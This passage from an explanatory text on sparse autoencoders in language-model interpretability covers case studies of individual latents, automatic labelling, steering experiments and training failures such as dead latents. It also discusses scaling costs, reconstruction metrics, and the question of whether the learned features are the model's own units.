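The latent also misses some Arabic. It is inactive on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent is active instead. The tokeniser often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the latent usually responds only to the second, while yet another latent responds to the first. This split between the two tokens comes from the tokeniser rather than the Arabic language, and it shows how much the units of the input can shape the latents.

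The latent's direct effect on the logits was close to zero for most tokens, but it strongly promoted a small, separate group that mostly encode Arabic characters. Ablating the latent throughout a passage made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its highest observed value while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" changed the continuation in line with the Arabic interpretation. SAE training doesn't use the weights that come after the MLP activations, so the agreement between these effects and the interpretation is evidence about the model as well as about the text.

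The Arabic latent's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic, and the one whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which had a different random initialization, also learned an Arabic latent, and its activations correlated with the original's at 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

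The team had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to check, so they also tested more typical ones. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 slices of their activation ranges to avoid judging them only by their strongest examples. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that he found a unit quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for slices of latents and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about the unit. Weakly activating slices fitted their interpretations less well, which might mean that some latents point in slightly wrong directions.

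Work on MNIST classifiers had also produced interpretable latents, so the bigger advance here was the evidence about what the latents do. The transformer latents still failed to recover some of the MLP layer's benefit, 21 per cent with 4,096 latents and 5.5 per cent with 131,072. The team expected a long tail of rare features to make each further improvement harder.

### Writing labels automatically

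Bloom's 12 SAEs contain almost 295,000 latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. Auto-interpretation uses another language model to describe them. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023 to explain neurons. An explainer model receives passages with the neuron's activation marked on each token and writes a short description of the neuron. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and some new passages and predicts the activation on every token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

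*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare SAE latents with other ways of dividing the residual stream, mainly in two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, GPT-4 described one as words beginning with "w" (score 0.55), another as parts of people's names, especially surnames (0.33), and another as legal terms and court references (0.19). It described a fourth as actions performed by a subject or object, but this description scored −0.11, meaning it predicted where the latent would be active worse than chance.

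Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each method. In early layers, SAE latents scored far better than individual coordinates, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals. This advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE offered hardly any improvement in the final layer.

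The problem could be with the SAEs or with the test. Latents near the output are often easiest to describe by the tokens they promote, but the explainer model saw only the text that activated them. Bricken and colleagues tried to address this by giving their model, Claude, a latent's description and asking whether the latent would promote a given token. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

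Simulation is also expensive, because it needs a prediction for every latent on every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on one passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed cheaper tests, including detection scoring. In detection scoring, a judge model is given the description and a set of held-out passages, and it identifies the passages that activate the latent. If five of ten passages activate the latent and the judge picks those five plus one other, its accuracy is 90%. One call to the judge can cover several passages, and the judge doesn't have to predict a value for each token. A related test, fuzzing, highlights particular tokens, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on them.

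Detection scores depend on which inactive passages the judge is given. The label "text in a foreign language" is too broad for the Arabic latent, but it would score almost as well as "Arabic script" if the inactive passages were random samples of mostly English text. Including passages in Hebrew or Russian would lower the broader label's score.

The labels for Bloom's latents can depend heavily on the explainer model. For one layer 8 latent on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 produced "sentence fragments ending with a specific word", while GPT-4o mini identified the word as "can". For another, GPT-3.5's label was words related to technology and programming, while GPT-4o mini's was verbs and proper nouns that indicate existence or identity. This last label has an average score of 49, compared with 89 for the label "structured data formats or code snippets" on a third latent in the same layer. The low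 score is useful because either description would look plausible without it.

### Removing and swapping latents

A good label describes when a latent is active, but finding out whether the model uses that latent requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues first looked at a latent that is active on certain apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit for "s", the token that would complete a possessive or a word like "let's".

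They then tested groups of latents on a known task. Given a sentence like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on the sentence and on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. At each token, they edited the original activation x by changing a chosen set of latents to the values they had in the Vanessa version:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

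Here cⱼ is latent j's activation in the original sentence, c̄ⱼ its activation in the Vanessa version, and fⱼ its direction. An algorithm chose the order in which to add latents to the set. The model's predictions approached those for the Vanessa sentence with fewer and smaller changes than when the team swapped principal components. With the sparsest dictionaries, the predictions ended further from the target because the reconstructions had lost some of the information.

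*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* follows latents through several layers of GPT-2 small using Bloom's SAEs. It ablates latents one at a time, records which latents in the next layer change most, and links the strongest effects into paths. To keep reconstruction errors from distorting the results, it adds to the real activation only the difference between the SAE's reconstructions with and without the latent.

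After "Copyright (C", GPT-2 gives a closing bracket a probability of 82 per cent, and one of the paths seemed to represent being inside brackets. In a different sentence, about the programming language Lisp, the model gave a closing bracket 42 per cent. Ablating the path removed essentially all of this probability, while ablating an arbitrary path of the same length removed only 3 percentage points. Ablating a path for acronyms had a similar effect. After "Foreign Direct Investment (F", it cut the probability of "DI" from 99.9 to about 19 per cent, while the control ablation cut it by 1.5 points.

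Two further paths, which seemed to concern words beginning with C, did not clearly pass the test. Removing either one eliminated the model's top prediction, but so did removing an arbitrary path. Keeping only a path's latents ruined the model's output. On hundreds of unrelated passages, ablation should ideally have had no effect, but it produced what looked like random noise. The bracket and acronym latents therefore matter in the right contexts, but they are not self-contained circuits.

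### One latent from token to steered text

Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind give the clearest example of researchers tracing a GPT-2 latent from a token to a change in behaviour. They started from an existing method of steering GPT-2 XL. Its inventors ran the model on "Anger" and on "Calm" and subtracted the "Calm" activations from the "Anger" activations. They then multiplied the difference by 10 and added it to the residual stream while the model continued the prompt "I think you're", which made the continuations angrier.

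Conmy and Nanda trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream before layer 20. Most of the latents were never active, and they did not consider it a particularly good SAE. GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", so they looked at the second token, where attention has had a chance to combine the two. An SAE with an L0 of about 60 typically has several dozen active latents on a single token. They ranked these by activation, and the strongest accounted for 16 per cent of total activation.

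The passages that most activated this latent were about anger, and so were the tokens it promoted. To test whether the direction could also produce anger, the researchers discarded the rest of the vector and added only the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at "think" in the prompt "I think you're".

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes, often into nonsense. The experiment therefore measured both the share of continuations containing words from a list of angry vocabulary and the model's loss on ordinary text with the same vector added. Across a range of strengths, the single latent produced a larger share of angry continuations than the original steering vector did at the same loss. At the strength that produced the most angry words, the continuations still made sense, although many were insults. The word list was crude and missed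 at least one of these, "you're a fool".

The latent probably did better because the original vector also contains the other differences between "Anger" and "Calm", including the spelling of the word pieces. However, the angriest continuations required just over 30 times the latent's normal activation on "Anger", far outside GPT-2's usual range. The experiment shows that the direction can cause angry text, but not that GPT-2 uses this latent when it writes angry text on its own.

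The results were less clear for a steering vector for weddings, made by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". The SAE split the activations into mostly interpretable latents, including two for "wedding" or "weddings", one for plurals, one for words ending in "-ly" and several for spaces. Keeping only the latents that seemed relevant made the steering vector much worse. Some of the most important latents were active at the end of the subtracted sentence, and the team could not explain why. Subtracting two directions for spaces, which came only from padding the prompts to equal length, improved the original vector.

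### Twelve layers, twelve dictionaries

Bloom's SAEs learned a separate dictionary for each layer of GPT-2, although the residual stream carries most of a layer's input on to the next. Their training therefore didn't link the bracket latent in layer 5 to the one in layer 6. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues matched latents in neighbouring layers by their statistics. Many had a close counterpart in the previous layer, some behaved like logical combinations of earlier latents, and others became more specialised with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* uses a single dictionary for all layers. For a given token, many of its latents were active at only one layer, contrary to the paper's expectation that a latent would stay on once active because the stream preserves information. Transcoders instead model the computation that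 connects one layer to the next.

Layers also seem to represent different kinds of features. In an eight-layer transformer, Anthropic found that latents in the last MLP layer resembled those of the one-layer model, often responding to single tokens and predicting likely next tokens. The most abstract latents, such as those for causes of death, interpersonal conflict or body language, seemed to be in layers 4 to 6. This is only an impression, because the team was looking for latents relevant to safety and did not survey the latents carefully.

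GPT-2 small remains a standard test case in 2026, but most of its public SAEs are old. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists SAE releases from February to July 2024, by Bloom, OpenAI, Apollo Research and others. The page's 2026 entries are ICA Lens, a project by Liu, Han and colleagues, and the model's own MLP neurons. Newer suites, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 family, cover newer models.

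The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* provides an SAE for each of this small model's 30 layers, all with 18,432 latents and the same settings. They are TopK SAEs with k set to 50, which avoids the uneven sparsity pressure that complicates Bloom's comparison between layers. Explained variance is highest in layer 11 (0.989) and lowest in the last layer (0.873).

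## What larger dictionaries cost and how their training fails

An SAE with R latents for each of an activation's d dimensions has about 2Rd² weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. With 16 latents per dimension, an SAE on an MNIST layer of 32 neurons has 512 latents and about 33,000 weights. GPT-2 small's residual stream is 24 times as wide, so the same design needs 576 times as many weights, or about 18.9 million. Training one such SAE for each of the 12 layers takes about 226 million weights, compared with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small. Bloom's SAEs have twice as many latents and about 453 million weights in total.

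Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of activations in the training data, and a larger dictionary needs more of both. Some of that compute is wasted, because many latents in a large dictionary can stop activating during training.

### Dead latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) counts a latent as dead when it has not activated in 10 million tokens. A dead latent seldom recovers by itself, because it gets no gradient while the input to its ReLU is negative. The L1 penalty makes latents more likely to die. Early in training, a latent's direction is close to random and does little for the reconstruction, but the penalty still pushes its value down. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the penalty as killing off features before they find a useful direction.

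The share of dead latents grows with the size of the SAE. When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents died. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found interpretable latents, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the latents were alive.

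Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents by resampling. At set points in training, they reset each dead latent to point towards an input the SAE was reconstructing badly. Anthropic found that very large SAEs could still easily end up with more than half their latents dead, and in January 2024 it proposed "ghost grads" (ghost gradients). The SAE first computes its reconstruction error, x − x̂. It then runs again with only the dead latents and with an exponential in place of the ReLU. Because an exponential's output and slope are always positive, gradients can reach every dead latent. The procedure scales the output of this second run to half the length of the error and adds a loss term for the mismatch between the two. This turns the dead latents towards the part of the input that the live ones fail to reconstruct. Because the scaled output is shorter than the error, the added term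 also tends to push the dead latents' values up until they activate normally.

Ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute. The extra compute can still be worthwhile. If half of an SAE's latents would die without ghost gradients, an SAE half the size trained with them has as many live latents and takes about the same compute. Anthropic soon found a bug in its code that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and it added notices to its earlier posts saying that its views on the method had changed.

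By April 2024, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 per cent of its latents were dead at the end of training. The encoder now started as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially read the same direction it wrote. The penalty coefficient λ rose from zero over the first 5 per cent of training, which gave latents time to become useful. The team also stopped fixing the length of the decoder directions and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. The team considered this the most important change but had not tested every change separately. The recipe worked for dictionaries with up to several million latents.

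Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, initialized the encoder in the same way and added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It uses the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512, to predict the reconstruction error. The squared error of that prediction, typically multiplied by 1/32, is added to the main loss. Because AuxK reuses encoder outputs that training already computes, it adds only about 10 per cent to the training compute. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7 per cent of latents were dead.

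The number of dead latents also depends on how long a latent must stay inactive to count as dead. A latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly, and a very large dictionary is meant to find such rare features.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that stay active, as in the earlier example where 2 became 1.5. If a latent acts alone and its direction has length 1, its activation drops by λ/2, whether it was strong or weak. Weak activations therefore lose a larger share, and those below λ/2 become zero.

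To measure this in trained SAEs, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the ones the encoder produced. TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the TopK SAEs must also have had better directions or a better choice of active latents. In a comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic found that TopK SAEs had clearly lower error than its standard SAEs at a given L0, although it had spent less effort on tuning the TopK SAEs.

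Besides its fixed number of latents per token, TopK has the drawback that an SAE trained with one k can reconstruct activations less accurately when it later uses many more latents. Gao and colleagues fixed this by training on two values of k at once, which made results at the original k slightly worse.

JumpReLU SAEs also avoid shrinkage, by penalising the number of active latents instead of their size. This number changes in jumps as the thresholds move, so training has to use an approximate gradient. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU for more than 400 SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models, because it reconstructed activations slightly better and let the number of active latents vary between tokens. Human raters found JumpReLU and TopK latents about equally interpretable, so the choice between them depends mainly on reconstruction and convenience.

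### What more latents buy

Anthropic's April update shows the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in a dictionary of fixed size. These SAEs all have 131,072 latents and decompose the residual stream of a four-layer transformer:

| L1 coefficient λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

Even these figures should be read with caution, because the team had seen cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1 per cent but lowered L0 by 30 per cent.

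Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. The number of tokens an SAE needed before its error stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. For GPT-4, ten times as many latents therefore require about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the compute per token grows in proportion to n, total compute rises about 45-fold.

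For SAEs on GPT-4 trained to that point, the normalised error fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on n. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.36 for a million. The error never falls below 0.20, however large n becomes. If the fit holds at larger sizes, no TopK dictionary trained this way with 32 active latents would explain more than about 80 per cent of the variance in these activations. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be a floor. They suggest the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, which the Conjecture team had also suspected in its much smaller language model. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

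Lower error is not the real aim, so the team also tested the latents in other ways on GPT-2 small. Removing a single latent affected an estimated 10 to 14 per cent of the output logits, compared with 60 per cent for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Most of their measures improved as dictionaries grew, but the trends did not hold at k = 512, where an SAE on a 768-dimensional activation is hardly sparse. Wider dictionaries also tend to split broad latents into narrower ones, so some of the extra latents may represent the same things in finer detail. In GPT-4, many of the latents' activations still did not fit a single meaning.

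Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, which was as far as their compute allowed but not enough for the error to level off. Sparsity made the run feasible. The encoder must calculate a value for every latent, but the decoder and the gradients need only the few that are active, so software that skips the rest can reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to six. At the largest sizes, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than the team's optimised one. The SAE was also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which the team thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

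### Storing and shuffling activations

Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store 8 billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. That is more than a hundred times what Bloom would have needed for a layer of GPT-2 small. Gemma Scope covers three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models, plus selected layers of the 27B model, and its stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes.

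Bloom generated activations during training, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Stored activations also let them retrain SAEs with different settings. Generating activations during training makes more sense when disk space is short, or when researchers already know which settings to use and can train all the SAEs together.

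Reading the activations back from disk was also a bottleneck. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a 131,072-latent SAE could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, or 8 billion activations in about a day. Training just one SAE at that speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team therefore set up servers that read the activations for a site and passed them to several training jobs at once. It shuffled the activations in groups of about a million, twice the size of Bloom's buffer, and guessed that a perfect shuffle would help little, but did not test this.

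In total, Gemma Scope took more than 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Studying one layer takes far less compute, but tracing a computation through a model requires dictionaries at many layers.

### Larger suites and cheaper training

Google DeepMind's next suite covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it involved training more than a trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the first suite. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab at the time.

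The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers, which need especially large amounts of memory and compute. If latents at each layer of GPT-2 small could write to that layer and every later one, the model's 12 layers would need 78 decoder matrices instead of 12. With 12,288 latents per layer, the decoders alone would have about 736 million weights, almost six times as many as GPT-2 small has parameters. Without sparse computation, memory and compute both grow with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used sparse computation like that of Gao and colleagues to bring the growth in compute closer to linear, and spread the weights over many chips.

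They also started the multi-layer dictionaries from latents in the finished single-layer SAEs instead of training from scratch. Many of these latents represented much the same thing at different layers, so they worked upwards from the earliest layer and dropped later latents that closely matched ones they had already chosen. They began training with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In one such dictionary, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that much of the learning had already happened in the single-layer SAEs.

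Reusing SAEs across model versions or grouping layers can also reduce the training needed. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version, as measured by the effect on loss. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base model's SAEs on chat responses. *Group-SAE* (2024) groups layers to reduce the number of SAEs to train.

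Ideally, an SAE would also learn to preserve the model's predictions, not just its activations, but this requires running the rest of the model forwards and backwards at every training step. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues trained a few of their SAEs on reconstruction error first and added the change in predictions to the objective only during a short final phase.

### Measuring the damage to the model

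When Gao and colleagues put the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, measured against setting the activation to zero. The same substitution made GPT-4's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of its pretraining compute.

The second figure, equivalent pretraining compute, comes from a curve of loss against compute for a family of models. Researchers use the curve to find the compute at which an ordinary model has the same loss as the model running on the reconstruction, then divide it by the original model's compute. Invented but plausible numbers show why the two measures differ so much. Suppose a small model like GPT-2 has a loss of 3.3, a much larger model has a loss of 2.0, and zeroing the activation raises either to 11. If an SAE adds 0.16 to each loss, it recovers 97.9 per cent of the loss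 in the small model and 98.2 per cent in the large one.

Now suppose that loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as compute C increases, with the part above the floor proportional to C^−0.15. The small model's loss is 1.6 above the floor, so adding 0.16 raises it to that of a model trained with (1.6/1.76)^(1/0.15), or about 53 per cent, of the compute. The large model's loss is only 0.3 above the floor, so the same increase raises it to that of a model trained with (0.3/0.46)^(1/0.15), or about 6 per cent, of the compute. The increase undoes much more training in the larger model because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

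KL divergence measures damage without relying on the token that actually came next. If p is the model's normal probability for each possible token and q its probability when it runs on the reconstruction, the divergence at one position is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero only if the model gives the same probabilities with the reconstruction as without it. Suppose the model normally gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.04. The KL divergence therefore reflects changes that can cancel out in the average loss. But it has no natural scale for comparing models. Much of a large model's advantage over smaller ones may come from a few difficult tokens, so losing that advantage could change the average divergence very little.

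Equivalent compute comes closest to showing how much capability is lost in reconstruction, but it is hard to use widely. Conmy agreed that zeroing activations is not a great baseline, but objected that equivalent compute takes more work, because it requires the losses of smaller models as well as the SAE's, and that it does not transfer well between sites. Replacing an attention block's output usually does little harm, replacing an MLP layer's output does more, and replacing the residual stream does the most. Gemma Scope's SAEs left similar shares of variance unexplained at all three sites, but those on the residual stream raised the loss more than the others. A single block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output changes the stream only slightly.

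Averages can also hide differences between texts. Gemma Scope's SAEs raised the loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. In the residual stream, reconstruction error was close to zero for the first few tokens, then rose before levelling off, so tests on very short passages may understate an SAE's error.

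Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to replace such scores with a statistical guarantee. They calculate an upper limit on a model's expected loss by adding four terms: the model's loss when it runs on a restricted set of latents collected from a calibration sample, the average change in loss that the full reconstruction causes, an allowance for text that needs latents outside the set, and a margin for sampling error. They count the limit as informative if it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, and they obtained informative limits for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. This standard is easy to meet, since uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8, compared with its normal loss of about 3.3. Their comparison between layers is more useful in practice. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave much tighter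 limits because the SAEs reconstructed them better and the rest of the model amplified the errors less. Depth made much less difference in GPT-2 small.

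## Whether the recovered features are the model's own

More computing power can reduce dead latents and reconstruction error, but neither improvement guarantees that the latents are units the network itself uses. Training rewards an SAE for describing activations accurately with few latents. If other features do this better than the network's own, the SAE will tend to learn those instead. The same doubt arose with MNIST, where latents for whole digits could have been clusters of similar images. The question is easier to investigate in language models, because researchers can pick a property such as a word's first letter, work out where a latent for it should be active, and look for exceptions.

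### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, broad latents often split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L". This split does little harm, since anyone who wants a general "starts with L" detector can combine the two.

Absorption causes more trouble. It affects features in a hierarchy, where a narrow feature never occurs without a broad one. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leave its general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The general latent then has an exception that nobody would guess from its label.

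A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose a broad feature A is active on 25 per cent of inputs and a narrow feature B on 5 per cent, always together with A, and that their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1. With one latent per feature, the average L1 penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The SAE could instead use one latent for A without B, active on 20 per cent of inputs, and another pointing along A + B, active at strength √2 on the 5 per cent where both features are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, and the average L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

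Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on synthetic data with these frequencies and two other, independent features. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When B occurred only with A, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for A and B but still recovered the other two.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One layer 3 SAE has a latent that detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a detector's activations that are correct with the share of cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. This general latent is inactive on "short", but a latent for that specific word is active. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it activates about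 five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. After the team removed the S component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where a single latent clearly dominates and the general latents are completely inactive. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has already copied the first letter to the position where the model answers.

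The reconstruction still contains the information, and the mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions might help researchers discover which features form hierarchies. But absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect a behavior. A latent that seems to track deception could stay inactive in the situations where a narrower latent has absorbed that feature.

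### Latents for combinations

Features can also merge when neither implies the other. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained a toy network on inputs that each combine one feature from each of two pairs, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. The network's two-dimensional activation stored the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on the other.

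A blue square with colour strength u and shape strength v is then the point (u, v). Latents along the axes represent it exactly, with a penalty of u + v. Latents along the four diagonals also represent it exactly, with a penalty of √2 times the larger of u and v. When both strengths are 1, the diagonal penalty is 1.41 instead of 2. If the strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the diagonals still have the lower average penalty, 0.94 compared with 1 for the axes. The trained SAEs mostly learned diagonals, one for each combination of colour and shape, across a wide range of learning rates and penalties.

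The team then let features appear alone on 75 per cent of inputs. Under the same assumptions, the axes now have the lower average penalty, 0.63 compared with 0.77. More SAEs found the true features, but some still learned combinations. The penalty alone does not explain those failures. Some training runs may have settled on a worse solution.

This toy case is unusually hard for SAEs because it has as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 100 combinations but only 20 features, and each combination would be ten times rarer than a feature. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features in such cases. But an SAE with a dictionary large enough for all 100 combinations could still learn those instead, so a larger dictionary may make this problem worse.

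### No natural dictionary size

Early work raised the hope that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be divided further. They looked for such a set in eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small.

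One experiment inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents increased the error because the smaller SAE already had a latent with nearly the same direction, so the combined SAE counted the same feature twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

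One of the unmatched latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error is 22 per cent higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with 13 per cent for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information altogether, rather than just representing it more coarsely. New latents kept improving the reconstruction at each doubling the team tested, up to 12,288 latents.

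The team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents to find out whether those latents could be divided. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

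This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of what smaller ones represent separately. It is weaker evidence that the parts are the model's real units, because they come from another SAE and explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Einstein was a famous scientist born in Germany, so a sensible-looking breakdown of his latent could reflect facts about him rather than how GPT-2 computes.

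Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30 per cent of their features (cited in Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). Researchers have made similar checks on audio SAEs.

### Circles and leftovers

Each SAE latent has one direction and one strength, which may not suit every property. The days of the week, for example, could be evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions. Adding three days would then be a rotation of about 154 degrees. An SAE with one latent per day could reconstruct all seven points perfectly with an L0 of 1, but a reader could not tell from the seven separate latents that the network adds days by rotation.

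GPT-2 seems to arrange weekdays in this way. Leask and colleagues note that Engels and colleagues (2024) found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. This counts against treating every latent as a complete feature, but it also supports SAEs, because researchers found the cycle by looking at the latents as a group.

SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In Leask and colleagues' series, making the dictionary 128 times larger reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, reduced it by only 6 per cent. Some of the remaining error must come from features missing from the dictionary, since adding latents from a larger SAE reduces it. But Chanin and colleagues cite evidence from Engels and colleagues that a sum of fixed directions cannot account for all of it.

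The remainder can be easy to forget in causal experiments. Chanin and colleagues, for example, added the SAE's error back to its reconstruction in their first-letter tests so that Gemma would behave normally. This is a sensible way to isolate one latent's effect, but the model's normal behaviour still depends partly on that error, which no latent describes.

### A giraffe latent in a network without giraffes

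In splitting, absorption and composition, an SAE comes close to the network's features but divides them in the wrong places. A more basic objection is that a sparse dictionary may describe the data passing through a network but miss the variables the network computes with.

Suppose a network of sixty layers draws animals on request. The first thirty layers convert a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for size, furriness, tail length and so on. The other thirty compute from these numbers which shapes to draw. Nothing in the second half represents "giraffe" as a unit. Setting the fifty numbers to suitable values could make the network draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

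An SAE trained on the second half might still learn a latent for giraffes. The fifty numbers matter in every drawing, while each animal appears in only a few, so one latent per animal gives a much sparser description. Merging the fifty numbers into one latent also lowers the L1 penalty, as it can with the strokes of a digit. A larger dictionary might add a latent for fat giraffes.

The giraffe latent would pass many of the usual tests. Its strongest examples would all be giraffes, and an explainer model would label it correctly. Steering with it would produce giraffes, because its direction sets all fifty numbers to the right values. But a complete list of such latents would not explain how the network draws or let anyone predict the unicorn.

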